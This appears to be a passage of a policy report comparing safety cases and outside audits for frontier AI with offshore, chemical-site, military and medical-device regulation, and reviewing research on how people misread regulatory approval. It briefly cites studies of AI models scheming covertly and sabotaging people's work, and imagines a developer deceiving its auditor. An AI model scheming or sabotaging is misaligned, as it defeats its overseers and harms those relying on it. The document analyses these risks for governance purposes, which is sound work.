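COMAH has features of both review and approval. As under an approval law, the activity is unlawful until the authority replies, but the reply does not have to be a yes. Unlike in a review without a veto, the authority can forbid operation and sometimes must. This arrangement appeals to a regulator worried about appearing to vouch for a plant, because officials get time to read the report and can stop the worst sites without ever having to declare that the rest have passed.

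HSE's *COMAH Safety reports*, which refers to an earlier version of the rules, describes a modest role for onshore assessors. They judge how complete the report is, using prima facie evidence, meaning what appears on the face of it. There is no prominent counterpart to the offshore warning that acceptance does not mean safe, perhaps because the onshore regime has no acceptance step.

Officials who apply a regulation may not keep its careful wording. Ireland's own COMAH regulations implement the same EU directive. The Health & Safety Authority's *Guidance to Inspectors on the Assessment of Safety Reports* (2017) sets criteria that, if met, "will allow the safety report to be accepted", and tells inspectors to reject a report that is seriously deficient. An Irish operator could naturally tell its neighbours that the authority had accepted its safety report, while a British operator with an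 equally good plant could say only that the authority had sent its conclusions.

Suppose one AI law copied the offshore regime and another copied COMAH, and officials learned on 20 March that Model M can take a novice past a critical step towards a biological weapon. Under the offshore version, they would refuse to accept the safety case, and M would stay unreleased. Under the COMAH version, they could block the release only if M's safeguards were seriously deficient, which they probably would be. If officials only doubted that the tests were thorough enough, the offshore regulator could still hold M back until the developer improved them, but the COMAH regulator would have to record its doubts and let the developer go ahead.

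### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan soon after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. Fuel could leak onto a very hot air pipe, a flaw that had been in the design for decades. The fleet had a recent safety case, but the Nimrod Review, the official inquiry into the accident's wider causes, concluded that a competent safety case would probably have revealed the danger.

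Charles Haddon-Cave, the barrister who led the Review, published it in October 2009. BAE Systems, the manufacturer, had done most of the work on the Nimrod safety case for the Ministry of Defence between 2001 and 2005, with QinetiQ, a defence technology company, as independent adviser. Haddon-Cave found the safety case full of errors. Most of the people involved had assumed that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for 30 years, so they treated the safety case as paperwork. BAE had left more than 40% of the hazards "open" and another 30% "unclassified", and had not made this clear to the ministry when it presented the work as finished.

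The Review held BAE, the ministry's Nimrod project team and QinetiQ all substantially responsible, even though the project team and QinetiQ had reviewed the safety case rather than written it. The project team had signed off work that it had not properly examined, and QinetiQ had supported the sign-off although its representatives had not read the key reports. Haddon-Cave criticised ten people by name, from all three organisations. He blamed two of them, both senior officers, for the effect of cuts and reorganisation rather than for the safety case itself.

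This is the best evidence on shared responsibility, though it concerns public blame, not legal liability. It suggests that a reviewer takes on responsibility by endorsing a case, even if it disclaims it, and that its share depends on how well it did the checking it had agreed to do. HSE's disclaimer would probably protect it from blame if its inspectors had read an offshore case carefully and the operator had lied in it, but would give little protection if they had not read the case.

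But no equivalent of HSE oversaw the Nimrod. The ministry bought the safety case, flew the aircraft and set the airworthiness rules. Haddon-Cave recommended an independent regulator, and the government created the Military Aviation Authority in 2010. A frontier developer that commissions, reviews and accepts its own safety case is in much the same position as the ministry before 2010.

Habli and colleagues take the accident as a warning that safety cases can turn into a bureaucratic exercise when the people writing them do not change how they think about safety. They also acknowledge the critics' point that little robust evidence shows safety cases work as a method of regulation. Industries tend to adopt them because they look sensible. In HSE's 2006 *Assessment Principles for Offshore Safety Cases (APOSC)*, by contrast, the head of its offshore division credited the regime with a significant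 part in a fall in incidents. He may be right, but he was judging his own regime, and much else about the industry changed in those years.

### Who writes, reviews and decides in AI

Buhl and colleagues (2024) describe a process in which the developer writes the safety case, somebody else reviews it, and a decision-maker uses it to decide whether to deploy the system. The reviewer might be an outside auditor, and the decision-maker might be the company's board or a regulator. A regulator might also both review the case and make the decision.

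One proposal for companies acting without a legal requirement is that one team writes the safety case, an internal review team evaluates and approves it, and senior management decides. The proposal's lighter option for regulation, which only requires companies to submit the case, would also leave the decision with management.

| | Who writes the argument? | Who reviews it? | Who decides whether to go ahead? |
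|---|---|---|---|
| Offshore platform | The operator | HSE with the energy secretary's officials | The operator, once the regulator accepts the case |
| New COMAH site | The operator | HSE or the nuclear regulator, with an environmental agency | The operator, once it has the conclusions, unless the authority prohibits operation |
| Nimrod | Mostly BAE Systems | The ministry's project team, with QinetiQ's advice | The Ministry of Defence |
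| Buhl and colleagues, self-regulation | A team at the developer | Another team at the developer | The developer's management |
| Buhl and colleagues, reporting duty | The developer | Officials, if they choose to | The developer |
| EU Code of Practice | The developer | The AI Office, usually after release | The developer |

Buhl and colleagues see it as an advantage that safety cases make the developer responsible for identifying adequate precautions and defending its choice. Under detailed rules, officials have to identify the precautions, although they know less about the technology than the companies do. Buhl and colleagues also acknowledge that an inadequate case will sometimes pass because review relies on subjective judgement, and that the documents may be too long, too technical or too secret for outsiders to check whether officials reviewed them properly.

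That last problem matters more for AI than for oil. An offshore operator must consult the workers' safety representatives when it prepares a safety case, so some of the people a fire could kill have a say in it. With AI, it is not obvious who could represent the people a biological attack might kill.

### Which developers promise safety cases?

Anthropic and Google DeepMind have both included safety cases in their safety frameworks (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026, *Clear, Compelling Arguments*). In February 2025 Google DeepMind promised that a model that reached one of its critical capability levels would go on general release only after "the appropriate corporate governance function" had judged its safety case adequate. Under Anthropic's October 2024 policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive in charge of the policy, made the final decision on deployment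 and had to share it with the board and with the trust that helps choose the board. Anthropic has since put more weight on regular risk reports.

OpenAI does not generally use the term. Under its April 2025 framework, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews reports on a model's capabilities and safeguards and makes a recommendation, which leadership can accept or reject. A board committee oversees the process. All three companies have signed the EU Code, so they must also give the AI Office a Model Report, whatever they call their internal documents.

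In engineering, the "risk owner" or duty holder is the person who decides whether to accept the remaining risk. Anthropic's 2024 policy identified its risk owners by job title. Google's phrase, "the appropriate corporate governance function", could mean almost anyone, so after an accident an outsider would have to ask Google who had made the decision.

### What developers lose by borrowing the form

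Feakins and colleagues work in safety assurance, the field that developed the method, and they think AI researchers have adopted the document without much of what made it useful. Their main complaint is that AI safety cases mostly address whether a finished model is safe to deploy, whereas engineers start a safety case when design begins and keep it up to date until the system goes out of use. The evidence in AI safety cases is often that testers could not get the model to do anything terrible. Aircraft engines, they argue, are safe because of engineering decisions throughout development, "not because when planes are tested they do not crash".

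Under their approach, the developer of Model M would have started recording, long before March, why it left certain biology papers in the training data, what it did to limit the resulting knowledge, and what risk remained after each step. The five-line case for M covers none of this. A reviewer who sees only the finished case cannot tell whether M lacks weapons knowledge because of careful design or luck. If it was luck, M may gain that knowledge in the next round of training.

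The comparison with engines has limits. Engineers understand why a turbine blade holds, but nobody can yet predict from a training recipe exactly what a model will be able to do. The safety argument for AI therefore has to rely more on testing, at least for now. This reliance makes the argument weaker, and it is a poor reason to skip the development records that could support it.

Frontier AI also has no settled equivalent of the standards and legal duties, sometimes called governance infrastructure, that surround a safety case in older industries. Carmakers have an international standard for the safety of electronic systems, and British offshore operators must reduce risks until further effort would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. Without such standards and duties, a safety case can become what engineers call "paper safety", a document that confirms a decision the company has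 already made.

The gap is clearest when someone has to accept the remaining risk. An offshore operator cannot simply declare that risk tolerable, because the law sets a test and HSE decides whether the safety case meets it. An AI developer both sets the test and decides whether its case meets it. Feakins and colleagues cite work by OpenAI and the model evaluator Apollo Research in which a training method cut the rate of scheming (covertly pursuing other goals) from over 10% to under 1%. They suggest that what remains may be the residual risk that the developer accepts. But the tests were designed to provoke scheming, so the rate doesn't measure risk in ordinary use. Even if the rate did carry over, its importance would depend on scale. At 0.5%, a model that carried out ten million tasks a day would scheme in 50,000 of them.

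The British rule about disproportionate effort does not settle the hardest cases either, though Feakins and colleagues hope it might. They note that even a very small chance of human extinction seems to make the severity of the risk infinite. If so, no precaution would ever be disproportionate, and a developer could never stop adding precautions and release the model. Someone has to decide what chance of catastrophe is low enough, and if no public authority does, the developer's executives will.

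### Is a safety case clearer than a test result?

Suppose model M fails every test of dangerous capabilities in March, so the developer releases it on 1 April. In June an attacker uses M to get past a step that the outside biologists had not put on their list.

If the developer had only a test report, nobody would have claimed that the tests were enough, and everyone involved could offer a defense that might be true. The testers could say that they had accurately reported how M did on the tasks they set, the biologists could say that nobody had asked them for a complete list, and the developer could say that it had relied on clean results from respected experts.

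The safety case contains that claim in its third line, where the developer asserts that M cannot take a novice past *any* of the steps that now stop novices. An investigator could ask the developer why it thought the list of steps was complete, and ask a reviewer who accepted the case why it did not raise that question. To that extent, a safety case clarifies responsibility better than a test result, because someone has to explain in it why the evidence is sufficient.

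A test report has the advantage, though, that the testers answer for the accuracy of their measurements and little else, which is easy to understand and fairly easy to check. The reviewer of a safety case takes on a broader and vaguer responsibility. If UK AISI suggested a better set of tests and the developer adopted it, the agency would have helped to write the argument it was reviewing, and each side could later cite the other's contribution. Shared responsibility can go badly wrong, as it did in the Nimrod case, where three organisations had put their names to the work and it took a major inquiry to establish that none of them had done its part properly.

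The claim holds only if the safety case names the person who accepted the remaining risk and the reviewer records which question it answered and what it did not check. HSE's guide nearly meets the second condition, because operators can read in it that nobody verified the facts before acceptance. The claim also depends on who can see the safety case. If an attack happened, the victims' families could learn from M's safety case who had judged the evidence sufficient, but under the EU Code the developer might have published only a summary.

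## What does an outside auditor vouch for?

An outside auditor vouches only for its answer to the question it is asked, and in 2026 auditors are seldom asked whether a model is safe enough to release. Under a new Illinois law, they will check whether developers follow their own published rules. Under a White House accord, they will check whether a company's controls work as the company intended. A draft federal bill would have them judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable, but it would not require anyone to publish the auditors' reports.

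### Testing, compliance and acceptable risk

People use "audit" for at least three jobs. In a model test, an outsider gives tasks to the model and reports how it did. In a compliance audit, an outsider compares the developer's conduct with a set of rules, which may be the developer's own framework. In a risk judgement, an outsider decides whether the remaining danger is low enough.

Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026), in *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims*, make a related distinction between descriptive and normative claims. A model's test score is a descriptive claim, but using it to argue that the model is safe enough to deploy is a normative claim and needs more support. For example, a developer may report that an outside team found no dangerous increase "above threshold" in a user's ability to make weapons. To assess that claim, the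 reader needs to know how the team ran the test and why the developer chose that threshold, and developers almost never publish either.

Testers have reason to keep their work separate from the release decision. In its 2023 system card for GPT-4, which describes the model's risks, OpenAI wrote that outside experts' participation in its tests was "not an endorsement of the deployment plans of OpenAI".

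A compliance audit is easier to mistake for a safety judgement, because a developer can pass or fail it. Suppose Model M's developer has a framework that allows release unless a model gets novices past three of the critical steps towards a biological weapon. In the March tests, M gets them past one. The safety committee reviews the result, and the company publishes a summary and releases M on 1 April. An auditor later finds that the developer ran every test it had promised, applied its threshold correctly and published on time.

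The developer has passed the audit, and deserves to. But nobody outside the company has considered whether even one step was too many, or why the company set the threshold at three. A more thorough auditor would not have helped, because the threshold was part of the rules the auditor was checking against.

### What a clean opinion means in accounting

Financial auditors have standard terms for how much they vouch for. To give *reasonable assurance*, an auditor gathers enough evidence to state a positive opinion, such as that a company's accounts are fair "in all material respects", meaning free of errors big enough to affect a reader's decisions. This assurance is high but not a guarantee, because auditors check samples and a skilled fraudster can deceive them. To give *limited assurance*, which is common for half-year accounts, the auditor mostly questions managers and looks for figures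 that don't fit, then reports only that it found no reason to think the accounts were wrong.

An auditor of M's developer might write either of these sentences:

- Reasonable assurance: "In our opinion, the developer complied with its framework in all material respects during 2028."
- Limited assurance: "Nothing has come to our attention that causes us to believe that the developer did not comply with its framework during 2028."

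After a week of interviews, an auditor might honestly sign the second sentence but not the first. A hospital choosing an AI supplier could easily miss the difference.

An audit opinion also identifies the accounts and period it covers and the accounting rules used, and states that managers are responsible for the accounts and the auditor for the opinion. A clean opinion does not mean that the company is well run or that its shares are worth buying.

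Accountants use the term *expectation gap* for the difference between what people expect of auditors and what auditors do. In a New Zealand study published in 1993, the accounting researcher Brenda Porter surveyed auditors, company officers, financial analysts, lawyers, journalists, members of the public and others. She asked them which duties on a list auditors had, which they should have, and how well auditors performed them. She attributed 34% of the gap to unreasonable expectations, 50% to duties that people could reasonably expect but that the law and professional standards did not require, and 16% to poor performance of existing duties.

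These percentages depend on which expectations Porter judged reasonable, and they come from one small country more than 30 years ago. Still, they count against the common view that the public just misunderstands auditing. If half the gap came from missing duties, explaining the existing duties more clearly would not have closed it. The same may be true of AI. It is reasonable to expect the auditor of M's developer to ask whether the threshold makes sense, even though the audit doesn't cover that question.

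### The certified breast implants

The scandal over the French implant maker Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) shows how much an outside auditor can miss. From 1997 TÜV Rheinland, a German certification company, assessed PIP's quality system, its procedures for designing, making and checking implants. TÜV also examined the design file, which described an approved medical silicone, but PIP was filling many implants with cheaper industrial silicone. French inspectors discovered this in March 2010, when hundreds of thousands of women around the world already had PIP implants. A French court later convicted PIP's founder, Jean-Claude Mas, of fraud.

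PIP's implants carried the CE mark, a manufacturer's declaration that its product meets EU requirements. The company could not lawfully use the mark on breast implants without a certificate from a body like TÜV, so TÜV had more power than most AI auditors will have. TÜV checked a design on paper and a set of procedures, from which it could not tell what was inside the implants that PIP was selling. A surgeon who saw the mark could still reasonably think that somebody independent had checked the implants.

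Elisabeth Schmitt, a German patient who had received PIP implants in 2008, sued TÜV for €40,000. She argued that TÜV would have discovered the fraud if it had looked at PIP's delivery notes and invoices. TÜV had visited the company eight times between 1998 and 2008, always with notice, and had never examined its business records or ordered tests of the implants.

In February 2017, the EU Court of Justice held in *Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland* (C-219/15) that certifiers had no general duty to make unannounced visits, test devices or examine business records. But if a certifier had evidence that a device might not meet the requirements, it had to take all the steps necessary to fulfil its obligations. The Court also held that certifiers were involved to protect patients, but it left the conditions for claiming damages to national law.

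So the law gave certifiers the job of protecting patients but did not generally require them to examine the products patients received. A 2017 EU regulation partly corrected this by requiring certifiers to make an unannounced visit at least once every five years.

An AI developer could cheat in much the same way, by giving its auditor a safer version of M than the one its customers use. An auditor who only read the developer's procedures would be unlikely to notice.

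### Illinois: checking developers against their own rules

Illinois became the first state to require large developers to hire independent auditors every year when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). The duty starts on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large frontier developer, whichever is later. Because the audits are annual and not tied to releases, M could be on sale for most of a year before an auditor looked at how the company had handled it.

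The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires the auditor to state whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the section of the Act on frameworks and transparency. The report must also explain any material deviations, assess the developer's internal controls in detail, and describe the auditor's methods and conflicts of interest. The lead auditor signs to certify the results. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other. The developer may pay the auditor, but the fee may not depend on the findings.

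The Act requires developers to have a framework and comply with it, but the framework describes thresholds "used by the large frontier developer". M's developer could therefore pass the audit with its threshold of three steps. Before Pritzker signed the bill, the law firm Akerman interpreted it to mean that auditors determine whether developers keep to their stated protocols, and the public has to judge the protocols on a "buyer beware" basis.

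The same section of the Act also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so an auditor checking compliance with the whole section should arguably compare the developer's public statements with its internal test results. The auditor would have a violation to report if the company had announced that M gave novices no help with weapons, but probably not if it had disclosed the one step and called the risk acceptable.

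The Act gives the auditor access to "all materials reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of published documents. The developer can insist that the auditor read them on the developer's premises and can restrict note-taking. An Illinois auditor can therefore see more paperwork than TÜV asked for, but the Act does not clearly entitle it to test the model. The Act also does not specify whether the auditor must provide reasonable or limited assurance. It calls for "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", which are well established for company accounts but barely exist for frontier AI.

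Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and the attorney general. Customers can read the auditor's findings, except what the developer removed to protect trade secrets or security, but they may have trouble using them to enforce anything. An earlier version of the bill, which passed the first chamber of the Illinois General Assembly, let only the attorney general sue for penalties and created no private right of action, though it preserved people's rights under other laws.

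### The federal draft: judging whether the risk is acceptable

Under the Great American AI Act draft of June 2026, CAISI would license "independent verification organizations", and large developers would have to hire one to check them every six months. These verifiers would do a compliance audit like the one in Illinois and also assess whether the developer's framework, governance and safeguards achieve "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation".

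The idea comes from Fathom, an organisation that promotes independent verification. *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, its article in the Washington Examiner, describes verification as an independent "crash test" rather than an audit of whether a lab kept its word. This understates what the bill requires, because verifiers would have to do both.

The US House of Representatives draft defines risk mitigation as acceptable if it is adequate to ensure that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the probability and magnitude of each. This test is hard to apply. Suppose M's medical uses would save 500 lives a year, and M adds a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of an attack that kills a million people. The expected loss is 100 lives a year, so M would save more lives than it would be expected to take. Many people would still refuse that trade, and knowledge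 of machine learning gives a verifier no special authority to make it for them. The draft does not require verifiers to compare expected lives in this way, but it gives no other method.

CAISI would have some control over how verifiers decide. Before licensing a verifier, it would have to find that every element of the applicant's plan was adequate to ensure that the models the verifier checked reached the acceptable level. CAISI would have to revoke the licence if the models failed to reach that level, which would give the verifier a strong commercial reason to be careful. The verifier would also have to tell CAISI within seven days of determining that an earlier favourable finding no longer held.

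The verifier would send its report to CAISI, and state attorneys general could opt in to receive it. The draft exempts the reports from freedom of information requests and does not require the developer to publish them. A hospital might therefore learn that a federally licensed verifier had checked M's developer without learning what the verifier concluded. Under the Illinois arrangement, by contrast, the public can read the result, but the audit addresses a narrower question.

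Victims of a catastrophe could rarely sue the verifier over its conclusion either. The draft makes verifiers immune from claims over catastrophic risks in the models they assess, except for wilful misconduct that causes death or serious injury. A verifier that had followed the rules could not legally be guilty of such misconduct. The sponsors may think that nobody would take the job without this protection, since one successful claim could bankrupt a small firm. But the immunity leaves losing a licence as the main penalty for a careless opinion.

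The sponsors' later bill, the FRONTIER Act, keeps the licensed verifiers. According to BillTrack50, a legislation tracking service, the verifiers would assess only "very large frontier developers", those with higher revenue and development spending.

### The auditors due by 31 December

The first outside auditors under any of these schemes should arrive much sooner. Six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump on 29 September 2026 ("super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI). The accord creates no new regulatory requirements, though Trump called it morally binding, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) reports that Trump called the approach corporate "self-policing".

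The companies promised internal controls on their models, an internal team to check those controls, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee. The outsider assesses whether "the controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended", according to the text quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026).

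The words "as intended" limit the auditor's task, because the company decides what it intends. If M's developer installs a filter meant to stop 90% of requests for help with weapons, and it does, the auditor can report that the filter operates as intended. The accord does not require the auditor to judge whether the other 10% matters. It also does not set a common testing method or provide for a government-appointed auditor, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out, so six favourable reports could be based on six different kinds of work.

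The White House later announced that the companies had agreed to hire an external auditor "to monitor model safety" by 31 December 2026, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. That sounds much broader than checking controls. The companies have until 31 January 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring the auditors, to put minimum standards for those controls in place, so an auditor that starts on time may at first have little to measure the company against.

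Under the accord, the auditor reports to the board committee, which must make sure that the company fixes any problems. None of the four commitments requires the company to publish the findings or send them to the government. The directors could therefore rely on the auditor's statement, but the public might have only the company's word that an audit took place. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said that the controls and audits should give people more confidence that the technology "will work as intended", which they might do if the companies choose to publish the results.

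### A more demanding kind of audit

Brundage and colleagues propose a form of frontier AI auditing meant to prevent several of these problems. Auditors would examine the whole company, including models it uses only internally, and would choose their own measures instead of accepting the developer's. They would cover misuse, unintended behaviour, information security and wider social harms such as addiction to AI. Each report would state its scope, its level of assurance and the assumptions behind its conclusions. The conclusions would lapse if those assumptions stopped being true, which could happen if the developer gave M a new tool.

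The paper's four assurance levels differ in how much the auditor examines and how far it has to take the company's word, so they are not simply new names for limited and reasonable assurance. The paper recommends the lowest level as a baseline for frontier AI generally. At that level, auditors rely heavily on information from the company, and their conclusions mostly concern the properties of a particular system. The paper recommends the next level as a near-term goal for the leading developers. Neither level would rule out the kind of deception that PIP practised.

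Boards and executives would get the full report, regulators would get it in some cases, and everyone else could get a summary or redacted version. The paper says customers, investors and insurers should be able to rely on the conclusions, and it suggests an audit could help a company show in court that it had taken reasonable care. It also predicts that developers that "pass rigorous audits" will gain a competitive advantage. That advantage could help fund the audits, but a company that uses a pass to sell its product has little reason to draw attention to the audit's scope. The paper acknowledges that auditors would still need good standards to audit against. Without a standard for acceptable risk, even a very thorough auditor of M's developer might not question the three-step threshold.

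Outside reviewers have already addressed part of that harder question. In October 2025 the nonprofit evaluator METR published a review of Anthropic's pilot report on the risk that its model Claude Opus 4 would sabotage people's work on its own initiative. METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low, though not zero, but disagreed with parts of the company's argument. The review, which anyone could read, assessed risk and not only compliance. But it covered one model and one kind of danger, so it gave no assurance about other dangers, such as a person using the model to plan an attack. The review also came five months after Anthropic released the model.

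Under Anthropic's April 2026 policy, outside reviewers receive private versions of its risk reports, while the public gets versions with as few redactions as possible. Vishwarupe and colleagues examined how this worked for Claude Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic announced that month. UK AISI and another outside group published evaluations of the model, but key sections of the risk report remained redacted and many capability results relied on Anthropic's own methods. Outsiders could not repeat the work behind the main safety claims, even though Vishwarupe and colleagues consider this the most cooperative disclosure they could find. Readers of such a review have to trust both the reviewer's judgement and its account of evidence that few others can see.

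| | What would the auditor's statement cover? | Would it judge whether the risk is acceptable? | Who would receive it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 315 | Compliance with the Act's rules and the developer's own framework | No | The public and state officials, with redactions |
| Great American AI Act draft | Compliance, and whether safeguards are adequate | Yes, by weighing benefits against catastrophic risk | CAISI, and state attorneys general who opt in |
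| White House accord | Whether controls work as the company intended | Not required | A committee of the company's board |
| Brundage and colleagues | The developer's safety claims, and its practices measured against standards | Only if the standards do | The board and executives in full; regulators in some cases; others in summary or with redactions |
| METR's 2025 review | Anthropic's argument about sabotage by one model | Partly; it judged how large the risk was | Anyone |

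## Do people read a review as approval, and do disclaimers correct them?

Many people read more into an official decision than officials meant by it, and a notice denying official approval usually does little to correct them. The best evidence comes from American studies of drugs, e-cigarettes and dietary supplements, so applying it to AI models requires some care. Short explanations of what nobody yet knows about a product have worked better than denials of approval, at least in experiments where people saw the explanation just before choosing.

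Suppose a newspaper reports that CAISI tested Model M before its release. A reader might wrongly conclude that the law required CAISI's permission to sell M. She might conclude that M is safe, although the testers reported only how it did on certain tasks. Or she might wrongly conclude that officials decided to release M and are responsible for it.

People can make one of these mistakes without the others. Someone who knows that CAISI has no veto may still overrate M's safety because experts have looked at it. Someone who thinks the government approved M may distrust the government too much to feel reassured. Asking people in a survey only whether they think a product is safe cannot show which of the three mistakes they are making.

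### What people think drug approval means

The US government does approve prescription drugs, so people who believe this can only be mistaken about what approval shows. Lisa Schwartz and Steven Woloshin, two physicians who studied how the public understands medical evidence, measured that mistake in a trial published in 2011, using a sample of 2,944 American adults from a research panel of about 30,000 households. According to the abstract in Global Family Doctor's *Communicating uncertainties about prescription drugs to the public*, 39% wrongly believed that the FDA approves only "extremely effective" drugs, and 25% wrongly believed that it approves only drugs without serious side effects.

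A drug whose benefits outweigh its harms may still do only a little good, and serious side effects may emerge later, as slides published by the National Academies note. Medical Xpress' *U.S. public may not be aware of important uncertainties about drug benefits* (2011) gives the example of the cholesterol drugs Zetia and Vytorin, which reached $1.8 billion in sales in 2007 before a study found no clinical benefit.

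Official vocabulary can raise expectations further. The FDA gives some promising drugs a "breakthrough" designation, which speeds up their development and review. In *A Randomized Trial Testing US Food and Drug Administration "Breakthrough" Language* (2015), Tamar Krishnamurti and her co-authors gave 597 Americans, recruited online, one of five descriptions of a lung cancer drug that the FDA had approved conditionally because it shrank tumours. One description gave only the facts, including that the drug met the breakthrough criteria, and others added a single word.

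In AJMC's *Dissecting the Patient Perception of FDA's Breakthrough Designation* (2015), 11% of participants who were given only the facts about a drug rated it very or completely effective. That rose to 25% when the description included "breakthrough" and 23% when it included "promising". The share who thought the evidence was strong rose from 43% to 63% with "breakthrough", although the evidence was the same. When asked at the end to choose between two drugs for a potentially deadly condition, 92% chose the one called a breakthrough over one that merely met the criteria. The participants were fairly young (36 on average) and well educated, so the exact percentages may not hold for the whole country. But because the researchers assigned the descriptions at random, the word itself very probably caused the difference.

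Many doctors also misunderstand what FDA approval means. In a survey reported by RAPS (2016), a professional society for regulatory specialists, 73% wrongly believed it means a drug is about as effective as other approved drugs. *Patient Perspectives on Approval Speed vs Evidentiary Certainty*, an interview study of cancer patients, found that many correctly took approval to mean that a drug's benefits outweigh its risks, while others thought it meant that the drug helps most people or beats the standard treatment.

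### Permission without a finding of safety

E-cigarettes are a closer example of the confusion that matters for AI because, like other new tobacco products, they need FDA authorisation, which is not a finding of safety. The agency weighs the chance that smokers will switch to a product against the chance that non-smokers will take it up. It can therefore authorise a product that is harmful but less so than cigarettes.

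In June 2022, Wackowski, Jeong and colleagues tested how people read these authorisations by showing an advertisement for an invented e-cigarette brand to 866 adult smokers and 859 people aged 15 to 20 (*The impact of exposure to FDA e-cigarette authorization messages on product perceptions*, 2024). The control group's version did not mention the FDA. Three other groups saw the claim "authorized for sale by FDA" in plain text, as a stamp or with the agency's logo. A fifth group read an invented news item about the authorisation, then saw the control advertisement.

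About 40% of participants agreed that the claim made them think the product was safe to use. That figure may be too high, because people tend to agree with statements that researchers put to them. Only 14–19% said the claim made them more interested in trying the product. Comparisons between groups gave weaker results. Adult smokers who read the news item rated the product as less harmful relative to cigarettes than the control group did, but none of the messages changed adult smokers' interest in it. Among young people who had already tried e-cigarettes, the logo raised the odds of being open to using the product about sixfold, but the margin of error ran from under twofold to almost 24-fold.

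Interviews help explain the 40%. For *Perceptions of FDA-authorized e-cigarettes and use interest among young adults*, La Capria, Hamilton-Moseley and colleagues (2024) interviewed 25 people in Maryland who did not use tobacco. Most took authorisation to mean approval and thought authorised products were safe to use. They talked about lab testing and quality control, and assumed the FDA had kept out harmful chemicals. Even so, few wanted to use the products, because they disliked e-cigarettes in general. One woman could not understand how the agency could authorise something that still seemed so harmful.

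The interviewees who spoke of approval knew that the products needed permission, but wrongly inferred that the products were safe. Even the researchers mistakenly described market authorisation as something the FDA grants in "urgent circumstances", citing its page on emergency use, which is a different procedure. If specialists in tobacco regulation can confuse two kinds of FDA authorisation, we can hardly expect a hospital manager to know what a CAISI evaluation involves.

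### The notice on dietary supplements

American manufacturers may sell vitamins, herbal pills and other dietary supplements without FDA approval. Under a 1994 law, manufacturers who claim on a label that a supplement helps the body must add, "This statement has not been evaluated by the Food and Drug Administration." They must also state that the product is not meant to treat or prevent disease. This disclaimer is probably the best-known attempt to tell consumers that a regulator has not vouched for a product.

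The FDA disclaimer on dietary supplements doesn't seem to work very well. Aaron Kesselheim, a Harvard physician and lawyer, and his co-authors reviewed 11 studies of it in 2015. Consumers either didn't notice the disclaimer or said it didn't change their view of the product, according to Tufts Health & Nutrition Letter's *Supplement Disclaimers Make Little Impact*. Many still believed that the FDA had evaluated a product after researchers showed them the disclaimer saying it had not. MM+M, a medical marketing magazine, reported that many consumers dismissed the disclaimer as "a mandatory statement of liability protection".

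In the review's largest survey, of 3,500 adults, 48.8% of supplement users and 45% of non-users thought a government agency had to approve appetite suppressants, herbal products and weight-loss supplements for effectiveness before sale. The question was a little unfair, since some appetite suppressants are prescription drugs and do need approval. Even so, supplement users, who had presumably seen the notice on the bottle, were no less likely than non-users to think approval was required.

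The disclaimer's wording may be part of the problem. Read literally, it says that the FDA has not evaluated a *statement*, so a careful reader could infer that the agency had checked the pills but not the claim about them. Its placement may also matter. *A content analysis of marketing on the packages of dietary supplements* (Hua, Granger and colleagues, 2021) examined weight-loss and muscle-building products and never found the disclaimer on the front of the package. Pharmacy Times reported that the FDA has considered letting companies repeat it less often on the label. According to HealthDay, Scott Gottlieb, a former head of the agency, told reporters that companies could then make the notice less noticeable, while the health department denied that it would be harder to find.

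A 2025 experiment suggests that small print does little to counter a claim on the front of a label. Assadourian, Peterson and Navar (2025), in *Label Statements and Perceived Health Benefits of Dietary Supplements*, showed 2,239 adults one of four labels for fish oil. Large trials have mostly found that fish oil does not prevent heart attacks, but 53.9% of those who saw a label with no health claim thought it would probably reduce the risk of one. With "supports heart health" on the label, the figure was 62.5%. A third label said that fish oil "may reduce" the risk of heart disease and explained on the back, in smaller type, that the research was not conclusive. With that label, the figure was 60.3%, still higher than with no health claim. The claims on the front also differed, so the experiment cannot isolate the effect of the small print.

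Disclaimers can even backfire. Green and Armstrong (2012), in *Evidence on the Effects of Mandatory Disclaimers in Advertising*, found no evidence that government-mandated disclaimers help consumers. In an experiment they ran for a Florida court case, 317 people compared advertisements for two dentists who offered implants. Only one dentist had credentials in implant dentistry, yet people who saw the state's disclaimer more often recommended the other. Research done for a lawsuit deserves some caution, and results from a confusing notice about dental credentials may not apply to a clear notice on another subject. Still, a legislature that plans to rely on a disclaimer should test it first.

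### Explanations worked better than denials

Schwartz and Woloshin also asked the same 2,944 people to choose between two heartburn drugs, one newly approved by the FDA and one approved eight years earlier. The older drug was the better choice because there had been more time to discover its side effects. Of the people given no explanation, 34% chose it, compared with 53% of those who first read that it takes time to establish the safety of new drugs.

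Participants also chose between two cholesterol drugs. The FDA had approved one because it lowered cholesterol and the other because it reduced heart attacks, which is what patients care about. An explanation that better test results do not always lead to better health raised the share choosing the drug that reduced heart attacks from 59% to 71%. Some participants also got direct advice on which kind of drug to ask for, but they did no better than those who got only the explanation.

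Krishnamurti and her co-authors found something similar when they explained, alongside the word "breakthrough", what the drug's approval depended on. Consultant360's *FDA's 'breakthrough drug' terminology confuses the public* reports that 10–16% of people who read the explanation wrongly thought the drug had been proven to save lives, compared with 31% of those who read only "breakthrough". Other researchers had some success with supplements. People they taught how the 1994 law works rated supplements as less safe and less effective than a control group did.

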